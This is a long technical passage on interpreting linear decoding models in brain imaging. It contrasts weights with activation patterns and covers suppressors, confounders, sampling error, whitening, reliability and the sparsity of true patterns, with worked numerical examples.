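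With several outputs, each output's pattern is unique only given the whole set. If the good output x₁ − x₂ is paired with x₁ + x₂, which also contains s, the joint formula gives the good output the pattern (0.5, −0.5) instead of (1, 0), even though its weights have not changed. Each column of A now describes how the features change with one output while the other stays fixed, so when the outputs are correlated, each output's pattern depends on what the other output is.

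Haufe and colleagues recommend interpreting a pattern only together with its signal estimate. For a supervised model, they suggest that accuracy on new data may indicate whether the pattern is worth interpreting. Chance-level accuracy is a good reason to reject a pattern, because the pattern then describes an output unrelated to the target. High accuracy is weaker evidence in favor of interpreting a pattern than it seems, as the confounded examples below show.

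### When the output pattern points along the signal pattern

Return to the forward model of the real signal, x = a s + ε, and assume that the noise ε is uncorrelated with s. Then Σ = aaᵀVar(s) + Σ_ε, where Σ_ε is the covariance matrix of the noise. Scale the weights so that wᵀa = 1, which makes the output equal to the signal plus leftover noise, ŷ = s + wᵀε. Multiplying Σ by w gives

Σw = a Var(s) + Σ_ε w.

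The first term is what one wants. Entry i of the second term is the covariance between the noise in feature i and the noise left in the output. So the output pattern has the right direction exactly when

Σ_ε w = k a

for some number k, zero included. Multiplying this by wᵀ shows that k is the variance of the leftover noise. Var(ŷ) is then Var(s) + k, and dividing by it gives p = a, so with this scaling even the length is right.

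If k = 0, the model has removed all the noise, as in the heartbeat example with weights (1, −1). The condition can also hold for a model with imperfect predictions, and it always holds for the best linear model, whose weights leave the least noise among all weights with wᵀa = 1. If a feature without signal (aᵢ = 0) still shared noise with the output, a small change to its weight could cancel some of that noise without affecting the signal. The best weights leave no such improvement, so the feature's entry in Σ_ε w must be zero. For two features that do contain the signal, we can change both weights while keeping wᵀa at 1. At the optimum, no such change reduces the noise, so their entries in Σ_ε w must be in the ratio aᵢ to aⱼ.

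The converse also holds. The leftover variance is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, so any weights that meet the condition minimize it. With unlimited data, therefore, the output pattern points along the signal pattern if and only if the weights are, up to scale, those of the best linear model for s.

Mauri and colleagues build the condition into their method for predicting age from brain scans. They compute the predictive weights as w = Σ_ε⁻¹a, so Σ_ε w = a. After rescaling, the variance of the remaining prediction error is 1/(aᵀΣ_ε⁻¹a), which is k. In the earlier two-class example, a is (1.5, 0) and the rescaled weights are (⅔, 4⁄3). Then Σ_ε w = (0.28, 0), which is about 0.19 times a, so the model's output pattern is exactly right even though the model still makes some mistakes.

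If a model ignores the second feature in that example, its output pattern points along (1, −0.09) instead of (1, 0), which is a small error. For the heartbeat data, the corresponding mistake produced (1, 0.8). In both cases the pattern includes a suppressor that the model failed to use. If the model had used it, the suppressor would have appeared in the weights instead.

The outputs of a near-optimal model correlate highly with those of the best model, so by the bound given earlier, each feature's correlation with the output can differ only slightly between the two models.

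The relation can also be used in reverse. If the pattern is known from a physical model or an earlier recording, w = Σ⁻¹a gives the direction of the best weights for the noise in a new recording. Haufe and colleagues point out that these weights can perform better than weights carried over from the old data when the signal sources are the same but the noise sources differ.

### Least squares and the target covariance

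Nobody knows Σ_ε or a in practice, so the weights have to come from a recorded target y. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, chooses the weights that satisfy Σw = c. The output pattern is then

p = Σw/Var(ŷ) = c/Var(ŷ),

which is proportional to the target covariance. It is longer than c/Var(y), the map of regression slopes on the recorded target, by a factor of 1/R², where R² is the share of the target's variance that the model accounts for. Nothing else distinguishes the two maps.

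The same result holds for linear discriminant analysis, which Haufe and colleagues show is equivalent to least squares if one codes the target as 1/N₊ for the N₊ cases of one class and −1/N₋ for the N₋ cases of the other. The output pattern points along the difference between the class means, as in the two-class example. Gjølbye and colleagues correctly note that the transformation completely removes the influence of suppressors in this case if the fit has no penalty. Subtracting one class mean from the other also removes it.

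For these methods, a feature-by-feature analysis therefore gives the same map as fitting a model and transforming its weights, so the model is not needed to obtain the map. This also holds in any finite sample, as long as w, Σ and c are all computed from that sample. Haufe and colleagues note that least squares improves the prediction of the target, but its pattern is no more informative than the separate covariances.

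They add that the equivalence is not exact for other loss functions, such as that of logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class. However, *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems* (2016) proves that with unlimited data, the coefficients for a broad family of such losses are a multiple of the least-squares coefficients if the features follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero. The proof uses Stein's lemma, by which the covariance of normal features x with a smooth function of wᵀx is Σw times the function's average slope. At the best coefficients, the features must have the same covariance with the model's predictions as with the target, so Σw is a multiple of c, whatever the true relation between features and target.

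Mauri and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that logistic regression again finds the direction Σ_ε⁻¹a if each class is normal with the same covariance matrix. This holds even when the classes are well separated, so the data as a whole are not normal. The two maps can differ for features with other distributions.

Correlation cannot replace covariance here. If we add a third sensor to the heartbeat example that records only the brain signal, x₃ = s, the signal is equally strong in the first and third sensors, and the covariances with s are (1, 0, 1). The correlations are (0.45, 0, 1), because the heartbeat inflates the variance of x₁. In a simulation by Haufe and colleagues on a 64-channel grid, the correlation map also faded where a disturbance overlapped with the signal, while the covariance map did not.

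For jointly normal variables, a zero in either map also means independence. Weichwald and colleagues remark that this is the only general case where this holds.

Fitting a model is useful in other cases. When the signal has no recorded target, researchers cannot compute the target covariance c and must first extract an estimate of the signal. A penalised fit does not satisfy Σw = c, so its output pattern differs from c and may be the better estimate when data are scarce. The output pattern also remains the one to use for auditing a particular model.

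### Errors and confounders in the recorded target

In discussing c, we have so far assumed that the recorded target is the signal. The target is usually a questionnaire score, a diagnosis or a button press that reflects the signal imperfectly.

An imperfect recording of the signal does not by itself distort the estimated pattern. Let y = s + n, where the recording error n is independent of both the signal and the noise in the features. Then Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, s) = a Var(s), the same as without the error. Wrong class labels can change only the length of c if the errors are random. Flipping 20% of the labels at random shrinks each covariance to 60% of its former value, and c keeps its direction as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

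The trouble starts when the recording error has something in common with the noise in the features. In general,

c = a Var(s) + Cov(ε, n),

and the second term pulls the map away from a unless it happens to be parallel to a. Suppose that in the heartbeat example the device that records the target also picks up the heart at half strength, so that y = s + 0.5d. The target covariance becomes (3, 2). The best weights are (1, −0.5), and they predict y without any error at all. Validation on new data would give this model a perfect score, although its pattern assigns the second sensor two thirds of the importance of the first.

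Even a weak correlation between the target and a large artefact can distort the estimated pattern. Haufe and colleagues mention EEG artefacts that are much larger than the brain signal. If an artefact has ten times the signal's standard deviation and a correlation of only 0.1 with the target, its covariance with the target is 0.1 × 10 = 1, in units where the brain signal's variance is 1. A channel that records the artefact then gets the same entry as a channel that records the signal. The two channels' correlations with the target still differ (0.1 and 1), which is why Haufe and colleagues accept correlation maps in such situations, even though noise distorts them.

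A confounder, a variable that influences both the target and the features, has the same effect. Mauri and colleagues give a clear example with brain scans of 100 people with Alzheimer's disease, whose average age was 77, and 336 controls, whose average age was 44. Ageing shrinks the brain whether or not a person has the disease. If both effects are linear, the difference between the group means at each voxel is

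disease effect + 33 × (effect of one year of ageing).

When Mauri and colleagues left age out of their forward model, the "disease" map mostly looked like a map of ageing. When they included it, the model estimated separate maps for age and disease, and the disease map highlighted the hippocampus, a region that Alzheimer's disease is known to damage. Predictive accuracy barely changed, from 0.874 without age to 0.881 with it, so accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the problem with the first map. Nobody knows the true map for real brains, so we can't tell from this comparison how accurate the corrected map is.

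The correction works only for measured confounders, and Mauri and colleagues warn that relevant ones may be unknown or unrecorded. More data of the same kind will not help. Weichwald and colleagues discuss a published suggestion that the amygdala strengthens memory by acting on the hippocampus. If so, amygdala activity should correlate with memory, and the correlation should vanish once hippocampal activity is known. Both predictions would also hold if the hippocampus drove both the amygdala and memory, or if a hidden process drove both the amygdala and the hippocampus. The two findings would support, at most, the conclusion that the amygdala is not a direct cause of memory, relative to the measured features.

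### Signals that occur together

Brain processes are often active at the same time, and so the "noise" around one signal includes others that correlate with it. Let two signals s₁ and s₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let each reach one feature:

x₁ = s₁ + e₁,  x₂ = s₂ + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise. The signal patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A researcher who records only s₁ finds the target covariance (1, 0.5), because x₂ contains a signal that tends to rise with s₁. If all the variables are normal, the data look exactly like those from a single signal that reaches the first feature at full strength and the second at half strength. No analysis of x and s₁ can tell the two situations apart.

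Recording both signals solves the problem. Regressing the features on s₁ and s₂ together means multiplying the covariances by the inverse of the signals' covariance matrix:

[1, 0.5; 0.5, 1] · [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1]⁻¹ = [1, 0; 0, 1].

The columns of the result are the two true patterns, but the separation depends on how accurately the signals are recorded. If the record of s₂ has an independent error with variance 1, part of the second signal's influence remains in the map for s₁, which becomes (1, 0.29). Independent recording error is harmful here, although it is harmless for a single signal. A poorly measured confounder causes the same problem.

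The formula for several outputs, A = ΣWΣ_ŝ⁻¹, can mislead in a less obvious way. It divides by the covariance of the model's outputs, which may not resemble the covariance of the signals. Suppose e₁ and e₂ have variance 1 and we predict both signals by least squares. Each prediction also uses the other signal's feature, because that makes it slightly more accurate. This raises the correlation between the outputs to 0.69, so the formula overcorrects.

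| Map for the first signal | Result |
|---|---|
| True signal pattern | (1, 0) |
| Covariance with s₁ alone | (1, 0.5) |
| Regression on s₁ and s₂ | (1, 0) |
| Regression on s₁ and a noisy record of s₂ | (1, 0.29) |
| Joint output patterns of two least-squares models | (2.33, −0.67) |

The last row correctly describes the outputs, since x₂ does fall if the first output rises while the second stays fixed. But it is badly wrong as a description of the signal, because s₁ has no effect on x₂. When the targets are recorded, regressing on the targets themselves is safer.

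Haufe and colleagues don't consider the entry of 0.5 a failure of interpretation, because x₂ and s₁ really are dependent. They are right if the goal is to find which features are associated with s₁. The surgeon in their example would need to know more, because removing the tissue behind x₂ would leave s₁ untouched. They also distinguish correlations that arise because the brain activates two processes together from those an experimenter creates by presenting two stimuli together. Data analysis can't separate these, but in the second case the experimenter can vary the stimuli independently next time.

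### Signals that nobody recorded

Without any recorded target, the model x = As + ε has to yield both the patterns and the signals, and it has too much freedom. For any invertible matrix R,

As = (AR)(R⁻¹s),

so the patterns AR with the signals R⁻¹s fit the data just as well. Requiring the signals to be uncorrelated and to have variance 1 still leaves every rotation open. Let x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₂ with two such signals, whose patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and define

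t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,  t₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

These are also uncorrelated with variance 1. Their patterns are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The patterns in one set are zero at half the features and those in the other are zero nowhere, but both sets give the same covariance matrix. An analyst who breaks the tie by choosing the sparser patterns has assumed sparsity and can't report it as a finding.

This ambiguity arises in Mauri and colleagues' model of brain scans, which explains the noise by a modest number of hidden factors. Rotating the factors changes their spatial maps but not the noise covariance, so Mauri and colleagues consider the individual maps meaningless. They instead display the main directions of variation of the whole covariance, which do not depend on the rotation. The ambiguity does not affect their map of age, because age is recorded.

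Other assumptions can single out one rotation. Independent component analysis looks for signals that are statistically independent, which is a stronger requirement than being uncorrelated. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent coin flips with values +1 and −1. Whenever the rotated signal t₁ is not zero, the two flips agree, so t₂ must be zero. The rotated signals are therefore uncorrelated but dependent, and the method can reject them. If s₁ and s₂ are normally distributed, t₁ and t₂ are also independent, so the method cannot rule them out. Haufe and colleagues made the signal of interest the only non-normal component in their simulation so that any such algorithm would find it reliably, and two different algorithms gave nearly identical results. Even then, the order, sign and scale of the components remain arbitrary.

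Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that different assumptions generally produce different patterns, so support for a decomposition has to come from outside it. In their resting EEG recording, they chose components with a strong rhythm at 8 to 13 cycles per second. They then tested whether a single current source in a model of the head could produce each pattern. Each of the five patterns closely matched that of a single source, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.98. This is good evidence that each component came mainly from one place, because the extraction did not use the physics of the head and a mixture of distant sources would usually not fit so well.

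## How accurately do finite samples recover the pattern?

The results so far mostly assume that the feature covariance matrix Σ and the target covariance c are known. In practice, both come from a sample of N cases, such as trials or participants, and another N cases would give somewhat different values. This sampling error affects the weights far more than the covariances.

### Errors in covariances and in weights

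The sample covariance of one feature with the target is an average of N products, so its typical error shrinks as 1/√N. For jointly normal data,

standard error of ĉⱼ ≈ √[(Var(xⱼ)·Var(y) + cⱼ²) / N].

The formula contains neither the number of features, M, nor the correlations between features, because the calculation for feature j uses no other feature.

A least-squares weight has to separate feature j from all the others. Let Rⱼ² be the share of xⱼ's variance that the other features can predict, and σ² the variance of the error that the best linear model still makes. For jointly normal data and a model with a constant term,

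standard error of ŵⱼ = √[σ² / ((N − M − 2) · Var(xⱼ) · (1 − Rⱼ²))].

This error becomes large if the other features nearly determine xⱼ, or if M approaches N. When there are as many features as cases, least squares has no unique solution.

Suppose N = 200, the target and all features have a variance of 1, and the best model explains half of the target's variance (σ² = 0.5). Suppose also that feature j is unrelated to the target.

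| Number of features | Error of the covariance | Error of the weight, uncorrelated features | Error of the weight, Rⱼ² = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 190 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

To get the last weight's error down to 0.07, one would need about 1,190 cases instead of 200.

The output pattern of a least-squares model is proportional to ĉ in any sample, so it avoids the instability of the weights used to compute it. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The data determine the sum of the two weights fairly well but determine poorly how that sum divides between the features, and the error in the difference is about 4.4 times the error in the sum. If one half of the data gives the weights (1, 0) and the other half gives (0, 1), multiplying by the covariance matrix produces the patterns (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1),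 which are nearly the same.

The errors in ĉ are small but not independent. The errors at two features unrelated to the target have the same correlation as the features themselves. So if neighbouring voxels have similar activity, a chance covariance with the target will appear as a coherent patch rather than as isolated specks.

### The trap of perfect fit

When features far outnumber participants, a flexible enough model can reproduce its training targets exactly, so that ŷ = y for every training case. Its training pattern Xŷ/(ŷᵀŷ), with X the centred features, then becomes

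Xy/(yᵀy),

which is the sample target covariance divided by the target's variance. Every model that fits perfectly has this same training pattern, whether it uses a few features or all of them, and even if somebody shuffled the targets before training.

Suppose a training set has two cases, one with features (1, 1) and target 1, and the other with features (−1, −1) and target −1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) all fit perfectly, and all three models have the training pattern (1, 1). This agreement follows from the algebra and would occur even with meaningless targets, but a researcher who compared the three patterns might take it as evidence that the finding is robust to the choice of model.

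Models with a penalty usually don't fit perfectly, but the closer their training outputs come to the targets, the closer the pattern comes to the plain covariance map. Patterns are usually computed on the training data, where this problem can arise. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* takes the covariance between the features and the model's predictions within each training set, then averages over 40 splits of the data. A reader needs to know how closely the model fitted its training targets to judge whether such a map contains anything that a feature-by-feature analysis would not.

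Computing the covariance between features and outputs on held-out cases avoids this problem. The outputs no longer reproduce targets the model was fitted to, so the covariance estimates Σw, the model's population pattern. Suppose the two features are uncorrelated in the population, each with variance 1, and the target is x₁. The three models above then have patterns in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). Only the first matches the direction of the true covariance between the features and the target, and the held-out patterns show that the models differ.

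However, computing the pattern on held-out data does not fix bad weights. Even a model trained on shuffled targets produces a nonzero pattern on held-out data, so one still has to check the model's accuracy on those cases.

A held-out pattern can be a better or worse estimate of c than the training covariance, depending on how well the data determine the model. With a very large held-out sample, the error of each entry of Σŵ for a least-squares model with standardised features is √(σ²/(N − M − 2)). This formula gives the values in the third column of the table and holds however correlated the features are. With 10 features the error is 0.05, slightly less than the 0.07 of the training covariance, because the extra cases give a more accurate Σ. With 190 features it is 0.25. Computing the pattern on the training cases hides this overfitting because it multiplies the weights by the same sample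 covariance matrix that produced their errors.

### Simulations with a known pattern

Researchers can measure accuracy against the signal pattern itself only if they plant the signal. Haufe and colleagues did this on an 8 × 8 grid of 64 simulated sensors. The signal had two compact blobs of opposite sign, in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor had blobs in the upper left, where it overlapped the signal, and in the upper right. The signal's value over time was the class label, +1 or −1, plus random noise. Each observation mixed 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% correlated background noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples, with a randomly chosen noise covariance for each dataset.

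They trained three logistic regressions on each dataset, one without a penalty, one with an L1 penalty and one with an L2 penalty, and chose the penalty strengths by cross-validation. For each model they computed one pattern with the usual formula and another with a lasso regression of the features on the model's output. The lasso sets small entries of the pattern to zero. They scored each estimated map by its correlation with the planted pattern.

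| Map | Correlation with the planted pattern |
|---|---|
| All six output patterns, and the covariance of each feature with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of each feature with the label | 0.87 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |

The seven maps in the first row did not differ significantly from one another, so fitting a model was not measurably better than using the plain covariance.

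Most of the gap between patterns and weights is systematic, not sampling error. The 1,000 samples were ample for 64 features, and more would have brought the weights closer to the best weights for removing the distractor, not to the planted pattern. All the weight maps had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so stable across the 100 datasets that they would have passed a significance test. The correlation map's lower score is also systematic, because the map fades in the corner where signal and distractor overlap.

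Haufe and colleagues also found that weights varied more across datasets than patterns did. Part of that variation would remain even with unlimited data, because each dataset had a different noise covariance and therefore different best weights. The comparison shows that patterns are more stable when the noise changes, which is useful when combining recordings, but it does not isolate the effect of a finite sample. In their experience with real recordings, weights can differ considerably even between datasets from the same person in the same session, while patterns stay relatively stable.

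The simulation provides little evidence about small samples or complicated patterns. The lasso patterns scored slightly lower than the ordinary ones here, but higher with fewer samples. That advantage depends on the planted truth being zero at most sensors. The plain covariance doesn't depend on this sparsity, so its error at each feature would be about the same for a signal spread over the whole grid.

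In their 2021 paper, Wilming and colleagues reused the grid and the blobs to compare explanation methods at different signal strengths. This time the signal was the class label. It made up 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8% of the data, and the distractor and the noise made up the rest in equal parts. For each level they generated 100 datasets, again of 1,000 samples, and trained unpenalised logistic regressions on 800 samples from each. At 8% the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate on the other 200. At 0% they were right half of the time on new data but 60% of the time on their training data, so they overfitted somewhat even with 800 cases for 64 features.

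Two scores measured how well an importance map separated the pixels with signal from the rest. The first, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel receives more importance than a randomly chosen other pixel, so guessing gives 0.5. The second is the fraction of highlighted pixels that contain signal when the threshold is high enough to exclude at least 90% of the pixels without signal. This second score barely penalises a map for missing signal pixels, so it is fair to models that use only some of them.

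Without any signal, every method performed at chance. As the signal grew, the pattern and three related methods approached a perfect score. LIME and two versions of permutation importance levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back through its layers to the inputs, scored in between. Permutation importance also produced some of the sparsest maps, with a few pixels standing out, and some of those pixels contained only the distractor. In a harder version, where the only signal was in the corner that the distractor also reached, the methods that highlight suppressors did even worse.

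The ranking partly follows from the scoring rule, which applies the association requirement. The benchmark also ignores signs and sizes, so a pattern can score near-perfectly if it highlights the right pixels, even if it gets their relative strengths wrong.

### Removing correlations before fitting

Weights are proportional to the pattern when features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so one might whiten the features before training, that is, transform them to have these properties. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether whitening stops explanation methods from highlighting suppressors.

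Clark and colleagues used four classification problems, one of them linear, each with 10,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The images contained T-shaped and L-shaped figures of four pixels on a noisy background. Smoothing the background made its pixels correlated and turned some of them into suppressors. Clark and colleagues trained a linear model and two kinds of neural network, all with at least 80% accuracy, and applied 16 explanation methods with each of five transformations. For a figure of k pixels, the first score was the share of the k highest-ranked pixels that belonged to the figure. The second score measured how far the importance in a map would have to move to match the figure.

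Correlated backgrounds lowered the average scores. Three of the transformations restored them almost to the level for uncorrelated backgrounds. These three are close variants that make the pixels uncorrelated while changing them as little as possible. Two others, Cholesky whitening and partial regression, helped less. Cholesky whitening goes through the pixels in a fixed order and removes from each the part that can be predicted from earlier pixels. Partial regression replaces each pixel with the part that cannot be predicted from all the others. The benefit also varied between explanation methods.

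Clark and colleagues then analysed a two-feature problem with one informative feature and one suppressor, and found the opposite. Only partial regression gave the suppressor a weight of zero. Their example has

Σ = [2, 0.8; 0.8, 1],  c = (1, 0),

so the best weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.8. After the most common form of whitening, known as sphering, the ratio is 1 to −0.37. The suppressor's weight has shrunk but has not vanished, because the new second feature is −0.30x₁ + 1.18x₂, which contains some of the signal in x₁. The weight is a correct description of the new feature. The error comes from drawing it on the map at the position of the old one.

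Partial regression produces the new features x₁ − 0.8x₂ and x₂ − 0.4x₁. The first is already the best model, so the second gets no weight. Clark and colleagues expect this to fail with more than two features, but for the best linear model it holds with any number, provided that no feature is an exact combination of the others. The weight of the new feature j is

cⱼ / (Var(xⱼ)·(1 − Rⱼ²)),

which is zero exactly when the original feature has no covariance with the target. In a finite sample, though, the division by 1 − Rⱼ² magnifies any error in ĉⱼ. Neighbouring pixels on a smoothed background predict each other almost perfectly, so 1 − Rⱼ² is tiny, and this may be why partial regression did poorly on the images. Multiplying the weights by Σ gives c without this division. For a linear model, there is therefore little reason to whiten the features only to make the weights readable.

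### Reliability in real data

Nobody knows the true pattern in real brain data, so researchers instead check whether the same analysis gives similar maps from different data. To measure split-half reliability, they divide the participants into two groups, compute a map from each and correlate the two maps across features.

Let t be the variance of the true covariances across features, and v the variance of the sampling error in each half of the data. When there are many features, the covariance maps from the two halves correlate on average at about t/(t + v), and each map correlates with the true map c at about the square root of that number. Suppose that the features and the target have variance 1 and that the associations are weak, with true covariances that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05.

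| Participants in each half | Correlation between the halves | Correlation of each half with c |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

A map can thus be a better guide to c than its modest reliability suggests.

*Multilayer meta-matching* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies, including *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability* (2023), as evidence that output patterns are highly reliable and similar across predictive models. Both findings fit the algebra above, because the pattern avoids the instability of the weights and models with similar outputs must have similar patterns. The similarity between models therefore adds little evidence that the pattern is correct, particularly if researchers computed it on training data that the models fitted closely.

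Reliability also depends on how well one measures each participant. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, predicted traits such as cognitive ability from the correlations between activity in different brain regions. A short scan measures these correlations imprecisely. Write the variance of a feature as b + m/T, where b is the real variation between people, T the length of each scan, and m/T the measurement noise. The squared standard error of a covariance near zero is then

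Var(y)·(b/N + m/(NT)).

A longer scan reduces only the second term, while more participants reduce both. Ooi and colleagues derived the same two kinds of terms, 1/N and 1/(NT), for prediction accuracy, and their formula explained 89% of the variation in accuracy on average across 76 traits in nine datasets. The benefit of longer scans relative to more participants began to diminish beyond 10 minutes per person for split-half reliability and beyond 20 minutes for prediction accuracy. They estimate that with 30-minute scans, a study needs about 900 participants to reach 80% of the highest achievable accuracy and about 2,500 to reach 90%.

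### Reliable but wrong

Ooi and colleagues warn that a reliable measurement may not be valid, because an artefact of the scanner hardware can appear in every recording. In the heartbeat example with the contaminated target, both halves of a large enough sample will give almost exactly the target covariance (3, 2). The reliability calculation does not use the correlation between these estimates and the signal pattern (1, 0).

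Estimates from different samples can also agree because of the estimation method. A procedure that ignored the data and always returned the same map would be perfectly reliable. *Task-guided generative adversarial networks for synthesizing and augmenting structural connectivity matrices* describes models trained partly on artificial brain-connection data. Models trained with one way of generating these data had less variable weights and predicted better than models trained with another. But the paper cautions that low variance is necessary but not sufficient for finding the connections that truly predict a trait. Artificial data add no new participants, so some of the extra stability could come from regularities that the generator imposes.

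### A large sample as a stand-in for the truth

Chen and colleagues compared maps from small samples with a "pseudo ground truth" map from a much larger sample. They were mainly studying meta-matching, which predicts a new trait from few participants by reusing models trained on other traits in large datasets. They wanted to know whether this pretraining distorts the output pattern.

The two target datasets had 1,019 young adults and 656 mostly older adults. The features were 87,571 correlations between the activity of pairs of brain regions. For each trait, they trained a kernel ridge regression, here equivalent to a linear model with an L2 penalty, on a full dataset without pretraining. They used the covariance of each feature with this model's predictions as the pseudo ground truth. They then drew 100 participants, trained or adapted each kind of model on them, computed its pattern over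 the same 100 people and correlated that pattern with the pseudo ground truth. They repeated this 100 times.

The most elaborate form of meta-matching predicted traits much better than a kernel ridge regression trained on the 100 participants alone, but the two methods' patterns agreed equally well with the pseudo ground truth. Patterns from ordinary transfer learning, which retrains the last layers of a pretrained network, agreed with it least. Chen and colleagues conclude that the better predictions did not make the pattern less accurate.

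The comparison has two weaknesses. The small kernel ridge regression uses the same method as the pseudo ground truth, which may favour it over the pretrained models. The 100 participants also belong to the full dataset. If a trait had no relation to the brain and the models fit their training data closely, both patterns would be covariance maps of noise, but the overlap would still make them correlate at about √(100/1,019) = 0.31 for the young adults and √(100/656) = 0.39 for the other dataset. Leaving the 100 participants out of the pseudo ground truth would remove this overlap.

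Even without overlap, a pseudo ground truth can measure only how closely a small-sample map matches a large-sample one. If head movement or age affects both the trait and the features, that influence is also present in the full dataset, and a small-sample map will score higher for reproducing it.

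## Do true patterns have any structure of their own?

A sparse or smooth estimate is misleading only if the true pattern is neither. Wilming and colleagues observed in 2021 that nobody can ensure that an activation pattern is simple. Haufe and colleagues don't make the much stronger claim that true patterns have no structure at all. They treat sparsity as an open question for each signal, and note that a sparse estimate of the pattern helps only if the signal is confined to a few features.

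The strong claim could mean that true patterns aren't sparse, that they aren't smooth, or that they don't inherit the structure of the weights. Only the last holds for linear models in general. Whether a pattern is sparse or smooth depends on how the data arose and on what one counts as a feature.

### What the forward model allows

In the forward model x = a s + noise, the signal pattern a can be any vector, because multiplying any list of numbers by a signal and adding noise produces a valid dataset with that list as its pattern. The model therefore allows erratic, sparse and smooth patterns equally.

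A linear model also contains no information about where its features are. Suppose that somebody shuffles the pixels of every image in a dataset in the same way. If P is the matrix that does the shuffling, the covariance matrix Σ becomes PΣPᵀ and the weights become Pw. The new pattern is then proportional to

PΣPᵀPw = PΣw,

because PᵀP is the identity matrix. This is the old pattern, shuffled. The outputs and the accuracy stay exactly the same, although a smooth map has turned into speckle.

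*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) lists the ways of recoding the features that leave a trained model's predictions unchanged. Without a penalty, any invertible linear recoding does. With an L2 penalty, rotations still do, and with an L1 penalty, only reorderings and changes of sign do. Since reordering the features never changes the predictions, none of these fits can use information about which features are neighbours. To bring the layout of the brain into their model, Michel, Gramfort and colleagues had to add a special penalty, described in *Total variation regularization for fMRI-based prediction of behaviour* (2011).

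An example from Li and colleagues shows what the ordinary fits miss. Let each case have a single nonzero feature out of 64, with the value +1 or −1, and let the target be that value. The weights (1, 1, …, 1) predict perfectly, and each feature's covariance with the target is 1/64, so both maps are uniform. After 32 cases, at least half of the features have been zero in every case. Ridge regression gives these features a weight of zero, and their sample covariance with the target is also zero. A person looking at the map might guess that they behave like the other features, but nothing in the fit supports that guess.

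Whether we should expect exact zeros in a true pattern depends on the distribution we assume for its entries. If the entries of a come from a continuous distribution, such as the normal, the probability that any of them is exactly zero is itself zero. With two features, for example, the patterns that contain a zero form two lines in a plane, and lines have no area. But choosing a continuous distribution already assumes that exact zeros don't occur. Someone who believes that many features have no contact with the signal would choose a distribution that gives zero a positive probability.

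The argument also has little bearing on patterns that are sparse for practical purposes. If the entries are independent normal draws, the largest tenth contain about 44% of the sum of squares. If the logarithm of each entry's absolute value is normal with a standard deviation of 2, the largest tenth contain more than 99%. The second pattern is concentrated in a few features, even though neither pattern has any zeros.

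Simulations can't settle which kind of pattern is typical, because the experimenters choose the patterns. Haufe and colleagues, for example, chose the compact blobs they placed on their grid of sensors.

### Sparse weights, dense patterns

The relation between weights and patterns is easier to settle, because it follows from the formula. Take three features with variance 1 that all correlate at 0.6, and a model that uses only the first:

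[1, 0.6, 0.6; 0.6, 1, 0.6; 0.6, 0.6, 1] · (1, 0, 0) = (1, 0.6, 0.6).

Two of the three weights are zero, but the output pattern has no zeros. A sparse pattern doesn't imply sparse weights either. With the same covariance matrix, the weights (8, −3, −3) give the pattern (4.4, 0, 0), so a model that needs every feature can extract a signal that appears in only one.

Σw is a combination of the columns of Σ that belong to the nonzero weights. A model with one nonzero weight has a sparse pattern only if that feature is uncorrelated with most of the others. With several nonzero weights, zeros can also arise when the terms cancel, as they do for (8, −3, −3). Inferring from a sparse weight map that a signal is localised therefore requires an assumption about Σ, which people usually make without checking it.

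Smoothness doesn't carry over either, but correlations between features do limit the pattern. The bound given earlier for two outputs also applies to two features. If two features correlate at 0.99, their correlations with any output differ by at most 0.14, so their pattern entries must be nearly the same once the features are standardised, even if their weights are 5 and −4. The limit loosens quickly as the correlation between features falls. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.45, which hardly restricts a pattern whose correlations with the output are around 0.05.

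If "smooth" means that strongly correlated features have similar entries, every output pattern is smooth to some degree. If it means that features in neighbouring places have similar entries, the pattern is smooth only if the neighbours are correlated or the signal reaches them equally.

### Sparse in which features?

Whether a vector is sparse also depends on how one codes the features. Suppose an outcome changes at age 45 and is otherwise unrelated to age. A researcher might use a yes-or-no variable for each year from 21 to 69, with age 20 as the baseline. The 25 variables for ages 45 to 69 then all have the same nonzero coefficient. Another researcher might use the variables "21 or older", "22 or older" and so on. Only "45 or older" then has a nonzero coefficient, although the two models make identical predictions.

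*The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2023) discusses a similar example and measures how much such choices matter in practice. It reanalyses three published social science studies that each estimated one effect while adjusting for many control variables, using methods that assume only a few of the controls matter. In a study of abortion and crime, some of the 303 controls were redundant, and there were about 3 trillion ways to choose which ones to drop. The choice makes no difference to ordinary least squares, but it moved the sparsity-based estimates by 1.2 to 1.9 standard errors, depending on the type of crime. In a study of Black workers' occupations after the Second World War, a similar choice moved the estimate by more than three standard errors.

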